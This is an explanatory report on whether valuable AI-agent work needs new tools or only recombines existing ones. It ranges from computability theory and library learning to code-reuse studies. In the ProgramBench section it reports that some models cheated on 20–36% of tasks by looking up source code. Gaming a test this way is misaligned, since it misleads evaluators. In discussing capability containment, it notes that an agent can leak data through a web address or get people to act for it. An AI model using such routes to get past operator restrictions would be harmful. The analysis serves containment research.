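# How much valuable work by AI agents requires new primitives rather than combinations of existing ones

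## What counts as a new primitive and how to measure the need for one

An AI agent is an AI model, today usually a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. A tool is a function that ordinary software runs at the model's request, such as reading a file, searching the web, executing a program or sending an email. The model names the tool and its inputs, the software runs the tool and returns the output, and the model reads the output before choosing its next request. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* describes most agents as language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". It distinguishes them from workflows, in which a programmer sets the order of the calls in advance.

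An agent's toolset, the tools it may use, can be small. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had about 20 tools in April 2026, according to the company's *Seeing like an agent* (2026). *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compared the source code of 13 coding agents, found that six set their full list of tools before a session begins, while OpenAI's Codex CLI rebuilds its list before each request to the model. An agent can do far more than 20 tasks with 20 tools because it can compose them by running them in sequence, repeating them in a loop, or calling one only if another has returned a certain result.

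The textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* lists three mechanisms that every powerful programming language has: primitive expressions, means of combination and means of abstraction. Composing Programs' *Elements of Programming*, an online text in the same tradition, lists the same three and defines means of abstraction as those by which compound elements "can be named and manipulated as units". These terms also fit agents well. A primitive is an operation that a description treats as basic, composition is the arrangement of primitives, and a routine is a named, reusable procedure built from them.

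The claim to test is that most of the economically valuable work agents could do needs only composition, meaning existing operations arranged differently for each task. This seems plausible because so much office work consists of reading, calculating, writing and sending. One reason to doubt it is that clients often pay most for what nobody has done before. No study seems to measure the share directly.

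The answer matters for capability containment, which means limiting what an AI system can do rather than what it tries to do. Stein (2026) says in *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, that the underlying model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, and the available tools determine whether that tendency turns into harmful actions. If most valuable work only recombines existing operations, an operator could restrict an agent to a short approved list and lose little value. If much of the value depends on operations that do not exist yet, every such list blocks valuable work, and its users will press to lengthen it. Even a short list would not necessarily make the agent safe, since harmless operations can combine into harmful ones.

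### Agent skills

An agent skill is a packaged routine, made up of instructions, scripts or both, that an agent can load when a task calls for it. In the open Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file with a name, a description and instructions. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. At startup the agent loads only the names and descriptions of its skills. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, running scripts as needed.

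Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* uses PDF forms as its worked example. Claude already understood PDFs well but had limited ability to edit them, for instance to fill in a form. The skill provides instructions for filling in forms and a Python script that extracts a form's fields. Anthropic describes this as giving Claude new abilities, and in practice it does. But the script runs through the code execution Claude already had, so the skill adds no new tool.

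*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likens a tool to a system call, which is a program's basic request to the operating system, and a skill to a library routine. It gives a skill four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy for what to do, a condition for when to stop, and an interface for other software to call it. The policy may call other skills. Other papers use the term more loosely. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) counts six structurally different things that papers call skills, including extra model weights and stored records of past runs, so anyone comparing results has to check which one a paper means.

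*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of skill libraries as a shift "from generation to composition", in which the agent assembles its behaviour from tested parts instead of improvising each step. A measurement of the need for new primitives therefore has to specify the date at which a primitive counts as existing, because a job that requires a new routine in January requires only composition in February if someone has saved the routine by then.

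### Three meanings of "new primitive"

Saying that a task needs a new primitive can mean that it needs a new effect primitive, a new routine or a new method, and the implications are different for each.

An effect primitive, such as a camera or a payment call, senses or changes something outside the agent's own computation. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, an account by the US standards agency NIST of a workshop with about 140 experts, sorts tools into perception (databases, internet search, the physical world), reasoning (scratchpads, calculators, simulations) and action (logins, phone calls, robotic arms). Most of the perception and action tools are effect primitives. NIST also lists a sandboxed code interpreter under action, but an interpreter in a fully sealed environment would not be an effect primitive, because its programs neither sense nor change anything outside that environment.

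Tool names are a poor guide to whether an effect is new. Stein points out that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the user's login, or a code tool with an access token. If an agent already has one of these routes, adding another is convenient but doesn't let it reach anything new. An agent with a browser but no password can't reach the Drive at all. An effect therefore requires a new primitive when no combination of the agent's existing tools and permissions can produce it, and the missing primitive can be a permission rather than software.

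A new routine changes an agent's list of tools but not what the agent can do. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* advises developers to consider replacing separate tools that list users, list events and create an event with one tool that finds a free time and schedules a meeting. The smaller tools could together do everything the larger one does. Developers often still have good reasons to add such tools. Claude Code could always ask its user a question in plain text, but users found answering slow. Anthropic first tried attaching questions to a tool for presenting plans, which confused the model, and then tried a special text format, which the model did not follow reliably. A dedicated question tool worked. This gain in reliability is not evidence that the work needed a new primitive.

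The same caution applies to agents that write their own tools. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) presents them as a remedy for the "coverage limitations of static libraries" and discusses Voyager, an agent that builds up reusable code through trial and error. In this report's terms, most of these tools are new routines, not new primitives, because the code runs on an interpreter the agent already had. The exception is code that comes with access to an outside service the agent could not reach before.

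A new method is a technique or idea that was not on record before the task, whatever primitives it takes to carry it out. An agent that devised a better sorting algorithm would type it into a file with the same editing tool it uses to correct a spelling mistake, so a task can require invention without requiring a new operation. New methods matter to someone who wants to know how much work is creative, but they may not matter at all to an operator drawing up a list of permitted operations.

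### One job at four levels of detail

Suppose a firm asks an agent to match 400 supplier invoices to the payments that settled them. This work is ordinary. In O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, the entry *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists matching order forms with invoices among a clerk's tasks. Whether the job needs anything new still depends on granularity, the size of the units an analyst uses to compare it with earlier work.

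Every computer task is pure recombination when described in keystrokes and mouse movements, so that description can't show which tasks need new primitives. If each invoice in this job takes 50 keystrokes and clicks (a rough guess), the agent makes 20,000 of them, all using a mouse and the hundred or so keys on a keyboard. It could use the same keys to type a forged invoice or a proof of an unsolved theorem.

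Described in tool calls, the job might be 400 calls to read an invoice, 400 to query the bank records and 400 to update the ledger. The job is then composition if the agent has all three tools, but it needs a new effect primitive if the bank's system offers no connection that the agent can use.

A count of tool names can miss new work when one of the tools runs code, because the agent can write a new program that does all the matching and submit it as the input to a single call. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CIPO*, search the records of successful agent runs for recurring sequences. They keep the name of each tool and the names of its inputs but deliberately discard the input values, so that reading two different files counts as the same step twice. This is a sensible way to find routines, but as a measure of novelty it would miss the programs, where an agent with a code tool does most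 of its new work.

The job consists of four named routines, which are extracting the fields, looking up the supplier, matching on amount and date, and listing exceptions. The firm's existing procedures handle perhaps 350 of the invoices. The other 50 were paid in lump sums, each covering several invoices minus a discount. If nobody at the firm has a procedure for those, the job needs a new routine. It does not need a new method, because there are well-known computing techniques for finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total.

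The job described as a whole is old again, since accounts departments do it every month. But nobody has matched these particular 400 invoices before, so an analyst who compared complete projects strictly would have to call it new. At this level the result depends on how similar two jobs must be to count as the same.

The best of the four levels to use depends on the purpose, and the level at which agents perform best also varies. Li and colleagues compared single tools with composite skills from the same starting points and found the skill better in 37% of the situations they examined, the single tool better in 21%, and the two comparable in the rest. A skill saves steps but can hide an intermediate result that the agent needed to see. For containment, the tool call seems the best level because operators can usually allow or refuse an action there. A keystroke is too small to show what the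 agent intends, and a whole job is recognisable only after the agent has finished it.

### Coverage

Once an analyst has fixed the level, the need for new primitives becomes a quantity. Coverage is the share of tasks, by number or by value, that a given toolset can complete within a given number of steps. Let vᵢ be the value of task i, let T be the toolset and L the largest number of steps allowed, and let cᵢ(T, L) equal 1 if some arrangement of at most L calls to the tools in T completes task i, and 0 otherwise. Then

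coverage(T, L) = Σ vᵢ · cᵢ(T, L) ÷ Σ vᵢ

with both sums running over all tasks. The share that needs something new is one minus coverage. Setting every vᵢ to 1 gives coverage by number. (The word has another use nearby. In *WEFT* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, "tool coverage" is the share of available tools that a set of tasks exercises, which runs in the opposite direction.)

A higher step limit L can make up for a missing routine but not for a missing effect primitive. In the invoice example, an agent without a code tool needs 1,200 calls, or 400 if it has a routine that bundles the three calls for each invoice. Adding the routine moves the job from uncovered to covered if L is 500, but makes no difference to coverage if L is 1,200 or more, because the agent can then make every call individually. With no step limit, a universal toolset, meaning one that can express any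 computation, would lack only effect primitives.

Limits in practice are tight enough for this to matter. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) compared agents that operated a computer through its screen alone with agents that also had purpose-built tools, in runs of up to 15 steps. For most models, the tools raised accuracy and reduced the number of steps. An agent can in principle do much of what those tools do with a mouse and keyboard, so a good part of the gain probably came from needing fewer steps.

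New methods have to be measured separately, because cᵢ depends on whether a successful arrangement exists, even if nobody has found it. A task that needs an undiscovered algorithm therefore counts as covered. To capture invention, an analyst has to count only arrangements whose technique was on record before the task began. The difference between the two results is the value that depends on new methods. It is hard to estimate because nobody has a list of every technique on record.

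The share of work that existing primitives cover can change greatly when tasks are weighted by value instead of counted equally. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 of 100 tasks are worth $200 each and need nothing new, while the other five are worth $10,000 each and need new primitives. Existing primitives then cover 95% of the tasks but only about 28% of the value ($19,000 of $69,000).

Real prices are lopsided too, though less so than in the invented list. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 freelance projects, from architecture to game development, with the cost of the human work in each. The median was $200 and the mean $632.60, and some projects cost more than $10,000. The most successful agent tested completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only about 1.2% of the total payment available ($1,720 of $143,991). Grok 4 completed more projects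 than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%) but earned less ($858 against $1,180), so weighting by price reversed their ranking. Those agents date from October 2025 and newer models have overtaken them, but results will still be sensitive to weighting because the sensitivity comes from the spread of prices.

One difficulty with weighting by value is that a task's whole price counts as either covered or not covered. Suppose only $500 worth of the work in each of the five expensive tasks above needs the new operation. If the analyst splits the tasks into parts, coverage by value rises from 28% to about 96%. Both figures are defensible. The higher one measures how much of the labour is recombination, and the lower one measures how much of the work could be finished without the new operation. For an operator estimating the value lost to a restriction, the lower figure is usually the relevant one, because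 clients rarely pay for an unfinished bridge design.

Automation also changes prices. If agents cut the price of the 95 routine tasks from $200 to $20, coverage by value would drop below 4% even though the toolset had not changed. Comparisons over time should therefore use prices from a single date.

### What each kind of evidence can detect

Coverage defined this way cannot be measured directly. The available evidence relates to different meanings of "new primitive", as the table shows.

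| Evidence | New effect primitive | New routine | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of computation | Yes, as what no computation can supply | Only as a saving in steps | No |
| Code repositories and change histories | Sometimes, when code starts to call a new outside service | Yes | Rarely |
| Controlled experiments with toolsets and skills | Yes, if the experimenters add or remove one | Yes | Rarely, since most tasks have known solutions |
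| Benchmarks of paid work | Only if someone traces failures to a missing tool | Only with the same tracing | Rarely |
| Usage logs and occupational task data | Yes, as new kinds of tools or activities | Yes, as recurring sequences | No |
| Patents, research papers and AI-made discoveries | Sometimes, as new instruments | Rarely | Yes |

The entries for paid work may understate what existing toolsets cover. Completing a project proves that the agent's toolset covers it, but an agent can also fail with a sufficient toolset. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, incomplete work in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%, with some deliverables in more than one group. A truncated video may mean that the agent had no proper video editor, or that it used a good one badly. Success rates on such benchmarks are therefore a lower bound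 on coverage of the projects tested, and treating every failure as a need for a new primitive would overstate the need, perhaps greatly. The choice of projects, however, makes the need look smaller, because the index leaves out physical work, work that involves talking to the client and teamwork, where one would first look for missing effect primitives.

Usage data have a different limitation. They record what people do with the tools they have, so they omit jobs that people never gave to an agent because it had no means of doing them. Stein's dataset of 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software, can show a new kind of effect, such as a cryptocurrency transfer, soon after developers release a tool for it. But the study measures use by downloads rather than calls.

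Code histories come closest to a direct record of recombination, because an analyst can compare each line or function with everything written earlier. But this only compares text, so it can count a function as new when it implements a technique from the 1960s, and miss a new technique made entirely of familiar lines. Patents and research papers exist to record new methods, so they contain almost none of the ordinary work that an analyst would also have to count to estimate what share of work requires new primitives.

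## What theory says a fixed set of primitives can do

According to the theory of computation, an agent that can write and run programs never needs another computational primitive, whatever the task. This result doesn't account for how long the agent takes to find the right program or whether that program can reach anything outside the computer.

### The universality argument

The argument starts from the Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing advanced independently in the mid-1930s. A common formulation, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. A Turing machine is an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and an effective computation is roughly one that a person could do with pencil and paper by following fixed rules.

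One such machine, the universal Turing machine, can imitate any other whose description is on its tape. A general-purpose programming language such as Python can do whatever the universal machine does, up to the limits of the computer's memory. A shell is a tool that passes typed commands to the operating system. An agent with a shell can write and run programs in such a language, which makes its toolset universal. The agent could write a program for any calculation, file conversion or simulation that a developer might offer as a new tool.

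The thesis is not a theorem, because "effective" is an informal idea, but this matters little here because every software tool is already a program, so a programming language can express its computational part. No program can solve certain problems, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop, so a new software tool could not solve them either.

The set of ways to combine primitives can be just as small. *FAOPs* (Shanghooshabad, 2026), a formal theory of agent workflows, relies on Böhm and Jacopini's theorem that running steps in sequence, choosing between them and repeating them are enough to express any control flow that a flowchart can represent.

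At this level, the claim that most valuable work needs only composition is trivially true, because it holds for all computation. Even a new method, meaning a technique not yet on record, is on this view a program that nobody has found yet.

### What it costs to find the right sequence

Suppose an agent has 50 primitives and a job takes 10 calls in the right order. Ignoring the inputs to each call, there are 50¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 9.8 × 10¹⁶. A computer that tried a million of them per second would need about 3,100 years to try them all. Now suppose a developer adds one routine that does the work of seven of the calls, so that the job takes four. With 51 tools there are 51⁴ possible sequences, or about 6.8 million, which the same computer could try in about seven seconds. The routine does nothing the original 50 primitives couldn't do together, but it makes the search about 14 billion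 times shorter.

The number of possible sequences is the number of tools raised to the power of the number of calls. A good routine shrinks the search because it reduces the number of calls while adding only one tool. A routine that the job doesn't use only enlarges the search. For a job that takes 10 calls with 50 tools, one unused routine increases the number of sequences by 22%, and 100 unused routines increase it about 59,000-fold. Useful libraries can still be large. If routines cut the job to four calls, there are fewer sequences to search than in the original ten-call case until the toolset reaches about 17,700 entries.

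Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, analysed this trade-off for agents that learn by trial and error and are rewarded only when they reach a goal. They proved that in some environments, adding macroactions, which are fixed sequences of actions that run as a single action, makes the problem harder. Both their theory and their experiments showed smaller gains where solutions were less compressible, meaning they had fewer recurring patterns for a skill to capture. Skills also helped more with finding a first solution than with learning from experience already gathered. They estimate the difficulty of that learning as proportional to the number of actions times the length of the shortest solution. In the example above, this product falls from 500 to 204, a modest reduction compared with a factor of 14 billion.

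Agents built on language models don't search blindly, so these counts overstate what a routine saves them. If the model can narrow each choice to three tools, the ten-call job has 59,049 candidate sequences and the four-call job has 81, so the routine shrinks the search by a factor of 729. It also leaves fewer chances for error. A model that picks the right call 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake would finish about 60% of ten-call jobs and 81% of four-call jobs.

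Models can narrow their choices partly because they have already learned many routines in training. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) examined the internal states of open-source coding models and found reusable components that represent what a program computes, separate from the language and the implementation strategy. Models trained further on invented algorithms in Python alone could apply them in other languages. An explicit routine helps such a model little if it duplicates one the model has already learned, and it lengthens the list the model must choose from. In tests such as *Skill-Use* (2026), a longer list makes the right choice less likely.

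Mathematical statements can be much shorter when they use names defined in layers. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, measured this in MathLib, a library of several hundred thousand definitions and theorems for the proof checker Lean. They counted the tokens in each entry, then the primitive symbols it would contain if every reference were expanded until only primitives remained. Typical entries had roughly 50 to 120 tokens, whether they rested on a few layers of earlier definitions or on 300. The expanded length about doubled with each layer, and the longest entry expanded to around 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. Greater speed would not make up for missing names at that scale, because an agent a billion times faster than a person, the figure used in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026), would in effect only reduce 10¹⁰⁴ to 10⁹⁵.

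Names save much less for strings in which order matters and no rules relate one string to another. Aksenov and colleagues also proved that for these strings, even a fairly generous supply of names extends reach only in proportion to the number of symbols used, because most of the strings have no structure to exploit. Their data suggest that the mathematics people do is unusually compressible. Whether paid work is similarly compressible is an empirical question.

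### Library learning

In library learning, a program does this naming itself. It solves a set of problems, looks for fragments that recur in the solutions, and saves the useful ones as named routines so that later solutions are shorter. Ellis, Wong and colleagues built the best-known historical example, *DreamCoder* (2020), before large language models could write much useful code.

DreamCoder repeats three phases. It first searches for programs that solve its current tasks, trying the most probable ones first. It then rewrites the successful programs in equivalent forms to expose shared patterns. For example, programs that double every number in a list and programs that subtract one from every number can look quite different, but rewriting them shows that both apply some function to each element. DreamCoder saves that pattern, which programmers call *map*, as a routine in its library. It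 keeps a new routine only if the library and the rewritten programs become shorter in total. These routines reduce the number of calls in a solution. The third phase trains a neural network, on past solutions and on random programs from the library, to predict which routines a new task will need, which reduces the number of options worth trying at each call.

DreamCoder learned to filter a list, used that function to find the largest element, and used that in turn to find the nth largest. It could then sort a list of numbers by getting the largest, the second largest and so on. This program has five calls, and the search found it in less than 10 minutes. Written in the starting primitives, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it. Given 10 minutes per problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing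 problems before learning and 79.6% after. The neural network accounts for some of that rise, but across the domains the researchers tested, versions without library learning solved fewer problems than the full system.

In another experiment, DreamCoder started with little more than recursion and a few primitives from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp. After about five days on 64 processors, it had solved 20 introductory programming exercises and reinvented most of the standard routines for handling lists. Any modern language includes those routines, so starting without them added roughly five days of computing.

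*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) traces the systems that followed. Stitch found reusable fragments without exhaustive search, Babble was better at matching code that looks different but does the same thing, and LILO added a language model to propose programs. Most of this work stayed in small, artificial domains. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) tried to move beyond them by asking language models to merge several real code repositories around shared libraries. Language models now also invent routines. One system compared in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) is a GPT-5.2 model that solves pattern puzzles in Python and keeps its helper functions available for later attempts.

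Such a library can grow without being very useful. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined two systems whose developers had reported higher accuracy in mathematics. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas (small proven statements meant for reuse in larger proofs). In the logs of its successful proofs, only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE, which writes Python functions, ended with 15 learned functions and reused them correctly three times in 3,201 questions. When the researchers switched reuse off but kept the number of attempts the same, TroVE did better on three of four question sets. They credit the reported gains mainly to repeated attempts, with error correction in one system and majority voting in the other. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) found no direct reuse of lemmas in LEGO-Prover.

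These results are consistent with the search arithmetic, in which a routine saves search only if later tasks can use it. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions given to TroVE were too varied, and that Python's standard libraries already covered what they had in common. If so, Python already had most of the routines worth naming. Unless the agent reuses its new routines, a growing library isn't evidence that the work needed them.

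### What no composition can supply

Universality covers only computation. Shanghooshabad labels each basic step of a workflow with its outside effect, such as one web request, one database operation or one message to a queue. Steps that only compute have their own label and read nothing beyond their inputs. Sequences, branches and loops determine which steps run and how often but add no outside effects, so a workflow can have only the effects of its steps. For example, if every available step only reads, no workflow built from them, however long, can send an email.

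This holds only if the labels are accurate. Fetching a web page looks like reading, but an agent can use it to send data to someone else's server by putting the data in the address.

A missing credential is slightly different, because a password is a string of characters and a program can print any string. But a random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years, and would still require access to the service to find out which one works. The same applies to facts in general. A program can easily print every possible bank balance, but the output doesn't show which one is correct.

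Scientific agents often have both tools that compute and tools that fetch outside information. Panek, Roman and colleagues (2026) built ASTER, an agent for studying the atmospheres of planets around other stars. Besides a shell, a Python tool and web search, it has a tool that simulates the light spectrum a planet would produce and another that downloads observed spectra from NASA's Exoplanet Archive. The agent could in principle write its own simulator from published physics, and its own download script if the shell has internet access. But no program could replace the observations, which required a telescope. DreamCoder also depended on outside data. It learned 93% of a set of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, including Newton's law of gravitation, but only because its developers supplied numbers that obeyed each one.

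Some tools that look purely computational also contain facts. An image classifier only does arithmetic, but the numbers it uses come from training on a large collection of photographs, so an agent without such a collection could not rebuild it.

### The price of rebuilding

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, shows that computational tools are now often cheap to rebuild. An agent must recreate an entire program without seeing its source code. It has a shell and a text editor but no internet access or third-party code. Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. The benchmark's developers estimate that an engineer without AI would take between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests.

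Some programs cost more. A single run on one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best model scored 56% and every model failed on the most complex programs, The Decoder reported. The models may also have seen some of the original code in training. That matters less for estimating the cost of a missing tool than for measuring the models' skill, because an agent would usually be replacing something well known.

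A month earlier, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) had found much weaker results on a similar test. None of nine models fully recreated any of 200 programs, which included the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg, though newer models have since done better. Opus 4.7 came closest at the time, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. It used an average of 93 calls and $3.81 per program, although the limit was 1,000 steps. Each program is a composition that an agent with a shell can express, so the models had the tools they needed but lacked the ability, or perhaps the persistence, to find that composition.

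Both benchmarks still had to supply the agents with facts. The agents could run the original program to see how it behaved, and Yang and colleagues also provided images and specialised files that a model could not reasonably produce itself. In a separate test, they gave four models internet access, and a panel of AI judges flagged the three stronger ones for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the source code.

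An agent can't make up for a missing effect primitive with more computation. Someone else has to supply it, and the difficulty varies widely. An administrator can issue a bank login in a minute, while a space telescope takes years and billions of dollars. In the invoice example, an agent with a shell could probably write a new PDF reader within the day if it lost the old one, but if it lost its bank login, it could only ask for it back. Asking is itself an effect, though, and an agent that can message people may be able to get them to do things its own tools can't.

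### Whether universality makes the question empty

A sceptic could object that if any agent with a shell can express every computation, no work needs a new primitive and there is nothing to measure.

The sceptic is right about computation with unlimited time. But coverage, as defined earlier, depends on a limit to the number of steps, and every real agent has one because somebody pays for each call. DreamCoder's 32-call sorting program was expressible from the start but could not practically be found. The objection also doesn't apply to effects. An agent with no means of paying can't complete a task that requires a payment, whatever programs it can write.

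Researchers who study programming languages faced a similar problem, since practically all general-purpose languages can compute the same things, yet programmers regard some as more expressive than others. Felleisen's *On the Expressive Power of Programming Languages* formally defines this difference. Roughly, a feature adds expressive power if programmers without it would have to reorganise whole programs rather than replace each use of it on the spot. By that standard, a tool that bundles three calls adds no expressive power, because the agent can make the three calls wherever it would have used the tool. A tool that undoes all of an agent's file changes after a failure is more likely to add some, because without it the agent would have to save a copy before every change, which alters every step of the job.

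The objection is valid against simple counts of tools, because a new tool may not give an agent with a shell any effects, permissions or information that it could not already obtain.

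## Evidence from code repositories and change histories

An agent with a shell has every computational primitive, but it may still need a routine that nobody has written yet. Software repositories, which store every saved version of a project's files with its date, give some idea of how often programmers have needed such a routine. Results from several studies range from almost all code having been written before to almost none, mostly because the studies compare pieces of code of different sizes.

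### Building programs from existing code

*A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code* (Gabel and Su, 2010) estimates how much of a new project a programmer could complete if she could only copy and paste, but could see all the code anyone has ever written. Gabel and Su collected 420 million lines of open-source C, C++ and Java from about 6,000 projects and tried to assemble each project from pieces of the others. Each piece was a run of consecutive tokens, where a token is a single word or symbol such as a variable name or a bracket. They counted a token as redundant if it lay inside at least one run that also occurred elsewhere in the collection.

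With runs of six tokens, about one line, the median project was 55% to 70% redundant, depending on the language. Many of the failed matches differed only in the names programmers had chosen. When Gabel and Su replaced names consistently, so that lines with the same structure matched, redundancy rose to 98% in all three languages. With runs of 20 tokens, about three lines, redundancy was 48% to 72% with names replaced and less than 10% without. With runs of 120 tokens, it was below 3% either way. Even with names replaced and up to four tokens allowed to differ, redundancy was only 28% to 57% for runs of 35 tokens (five or six lines).

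Gabel and Su left out duplicate files, files with the same name, and the standard opening lines that load libraries. Their figures therefore mostly reflect programmers independently writing the same code rather than copying it. But the collection is a snapshot, so the matching code could be newer than the code it matches.

Change histories solve that problem because they record the order of events. In *Do the Fix Ingredients Already Exist?*, Martinez, Weimer and Monperrus (2014) examined 16,071 commits from six open-source Java projects. A commit is a set of changes that a programmer saves together. They kept the 7,076 commits that added executable code and checked whether every fragment in a commit had appeared earlier in the same project. When the fragments were whole lines, 3% to 17% of commits passed, depending on the project. When they were single tokens (words, numbers or symbols),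 31% to 52% passed. So in most of the projects, more than half of the commits introduced at least one token new to the project. Most of these tokens were presumably names and values, since Java has few keywords.

This test is strict, because a single new line makes a 500-line commit fail. *The Plastic Surgery Hypothesis* (Barr, Brun and colleagues, 2014) instead measured the share of each commit's added lines that already existed in the version of the project just before the commit. Across 15,723 commits to 12 Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation, the average share was 43%. About 10% of commits contained only existing lines, and 16% contained none. Counting lines that the project had deleted earlier raised the share only slightly, and the latest versions of the other projects contained only 9% of a commit's lines on average.

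At the level of single lines, new features recombine existing code about as much as bug fixes do. Barr and colleagues compared the two using the labels that developers had attached to their commits. The type of commit explained about 0.1% of the variation in how much of a commit already existed, and commit size explained about 4%.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2013), in *A Study of Repetitiveness of Code Changes in Software Evolution*, compared changes instead of finished code in 2,841 Java projects. They converted each edited method into a syntax tree, a diagram of how its expressions and statements nest. They represented each change as a pair of trees, from before and after the edit, and counted it as repeated if both trees matched those of another change. They ignored local variable names and the exact values of numbers and text.

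The study measured the size of a change by the height of its tree, which does not convert neatly into lines of code. In the median project, 63% of changes of height two also occurred in some other project. This share fell almost exponentially as height increased, to below 10% at height six and an average of less than 2% for larger changes.

Nguyen and colleagues found that small changes repeated more often across projects than within one (63% against 44% at height two), whereas Barr and colleagues found most of their matching lines within the same project. The difference probably comes from names. Barr's group required lines to match exactly, including project-specific names, while Nguyen's group ignored many names. Nguyen's group could also search thousands of other projects instead of 11. Programmers in different projects seem to make similar small edits using different names.

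### Which parts of a program repeat

In *On the Uniqueness of Code Redundancies*, Lin, Ponzanelli and colleagues (2017) searched for repeated runs of exactly the same nine tokens within each of 2,640 Java projects. Median redundancy was 97% in lines that import a library and 57% in the conditions that decide whether a loop continues. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar contrast between kinds of code changes. They found that 40% of changes to method calls, which invoke a named procedure, also occurred in another project, compared with 10% of changes to "if" statements and 5% of changes to ordinary counting loops. They suggest that size partly explains the difference, since an "if" statement contains everything inside its branches.

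Code that names existing components is therefore the most repetitive, and code that controls when they are used is less so. This is roughly what we would expect if programming were mostly composition, because the components would stay the same from one task to the next while the branches and loops around them changed.

A program can also be highly redundant without a few stock phrases making up most of it. In one project that Lin and colleagues examined closely, Microsoft's Thrifty, 80% of the tokens were in repeated sequences. The median repeated sequence occurred only twice, although the most common one occurred 743 times.

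The share of code changes that repeat others also varies between parts of a project. *The Uniqueness of Changes* (Ray, Nagappan and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 17 million changed lines in the Linux kernel and two Microsoft projects. It counted a changed line as unique if no similar edit appeared elsewhere in the project's history, using a threshold of 50 matching tokens, or seven to eight lines including any unchanged lines nearby. In Linux, 87% of changed lines were unique, as were 83% and 75% in the Microsoft projects. But within Linux, 97% of the changes to one file-system module (the part that keeps a journal of disk writes) were unique, compared with 6% of those to the sound drivers. Many drivers do similar jobs for slightly different hardware, which may explain much of the contrast.

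Much of this repetition is one person making the same edit in several places, not reusing earlier work. Ray and colleagues counted both of two similar edits as non-unique, including the first, and 42% of the non-unique changes had their match within the same commit to the same file. Most repeated patterns belonged to a single developer, and they lasted only about two months on average. Each pattern occurred an average of 3.3 or 3.4 times, and its first occurrence was new, so roughly three in ten of the "repeated" changes had no precedent in the period studied.

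Ray and colleagues also tested whether unique changes cause more bugs. For each change to a file, they counted the bug fixes to that file over the next one to six months, plus any fixes after release. At Microsoft, mostly repeated changes had about half the average count of mostly unique ones. In Linux the ratio was between 0.85 and 1.02, depending on the settings, so the difference was small or absent. The method is also crude because it attributes any later bug in the same file to the change. Unique changes may be riskier in some organisations, but this is weak evidence that they are generally harder to get right.

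### Copying whole files

Gabel and Su excluded copied files, the most obvious form of reuse. In *Beyond Dependencies*, Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024) measured how often files are copied, using World of Code, a collection that aims to cover all public open-source software. They identified the first repository to contain each version of a file, then looked for the same version in other repositories. Of about 16 billion file versions, 6.9% had been copied elsewhere, and 80% of projects contained at least one copied file.

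Jahanshahi and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound, because their method misses a copy if even one character has been changed. The 6.9% is also a share of file versions rather than files. If a file has 50 versions and someone copies the last one, only one version in 50 counts as reused, even though they copied the whole file. An earlier study by Mockus, cited by Lin and colleagues, found that over half of 13.2 million source files appeared in more than one project.

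Functions fall between lines and files in scale, and they are the natural unit for a routine because each is a named procedure that other code can call. Roy and Cordy, cited by Lin and colleagues, studied 15 Java and C systems and found that about 15% of Java methods and 2.5% of C functions were exact copies of others. These figures cover only exact matches within a small sample, so a search of all public code would probably find more.

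### How reuse falls as the unit grows

The table lists these results in order of size. Where it gives two figures for Gabel and Su, the first counts exact matches and the second counts matches with names replaced. The last column shows whether the comparison guaranteed that the matching code was older.

| Unit | Source | Share that already existed or repeated | Match had to be older? |
|---|---|---|---|
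| Single tokens | Martinez and colleagues | 31–52% of commits add only familiar tokens | Yes |
| About one line (6 tokens) | Gabel and Su | 55–70%; 98% | No |
| One line | Barr and colleagues | 43% of a commit's lines on average | Yes |
| About three lines (20 tokens) | Gabel and Su | 3–10%; 48–72% | No |
| Five or six lines (35 tokens) | Gabel and Su | 1–4%; 10–23% | No |
| Seven or eight lines (50 tokens) | Ray and colleagues | 13–25% of changed lines | No |
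| About 20 lines (120 tokens) | Gabel and Su | 0–1%; 1–3% | No |
| Function | Roy and Cordy, cited by Lin and colleagues | 15% of Java methods; 2.5% of C functions | No |
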